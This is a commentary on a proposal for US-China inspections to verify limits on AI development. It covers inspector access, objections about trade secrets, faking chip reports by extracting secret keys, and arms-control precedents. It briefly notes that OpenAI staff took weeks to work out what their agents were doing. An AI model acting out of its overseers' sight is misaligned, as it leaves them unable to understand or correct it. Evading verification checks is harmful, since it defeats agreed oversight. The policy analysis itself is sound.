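AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could already verify limits on AI development by sending inspectors into each other's companies. The inspectors would work alongside staff and have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and computing records. They could see which skills a company targets with its post-training data and allow only some of those skills.

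The essay responds to people who think rival states would first need technical proof. They argue that governments won't accept inspections that expose trade secrets, and that a determined state could fake its chips' reports of their work, for example by extracting the chips' secret keys. The essay answers that rivals already learn most secrets through spying and staff who change jobs, and that people inside the building don't have to rely on the chips' reports. It also argues that chip sales, satellite images and electricity use would reveal hidden data centres.

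The essay is too confident in calling it "largely trivial" to spot banned training. OpenAI's own staff had full access and still took weeks to work out what their agents were doing. Inspectors who stayed for months would probably do better than the investigators who had six days, but they would need engineers who know where to look. The claim about secrets is also doubtful, since Anthropic redacted much of METR's report because it thought the details would still help its rivals.

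Arms control offers some support for using human inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and checked every truck that left. In their data, 95% of bilateral treaties rely on the two states' own inspectors. But the inspectors at the missile factory only had to confirm that no truck carried a banned missile, which they could do without learning how the factory made the permitted ones. An inspector reading rollouts and reward code, by contrast, would learn a lot about how a company trains its models.

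Within one country, human inspectors with wide access seem good enough to start with, because a court can compel a company to hand over documents and punish it for lying, and the law can bind the inspectors to secrecy. Between rival states, inspectors might catch a company that was cheating its own government, but a government that took part in the cheating could alter several sets of records at once and frighten employees into silence. Technical proof would help most in that case. Waiting for it would mean at least three years without checks, based on Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' estimate for pre-training alone. It makes more sense to send inspectors first and show them less as the proofs improve.
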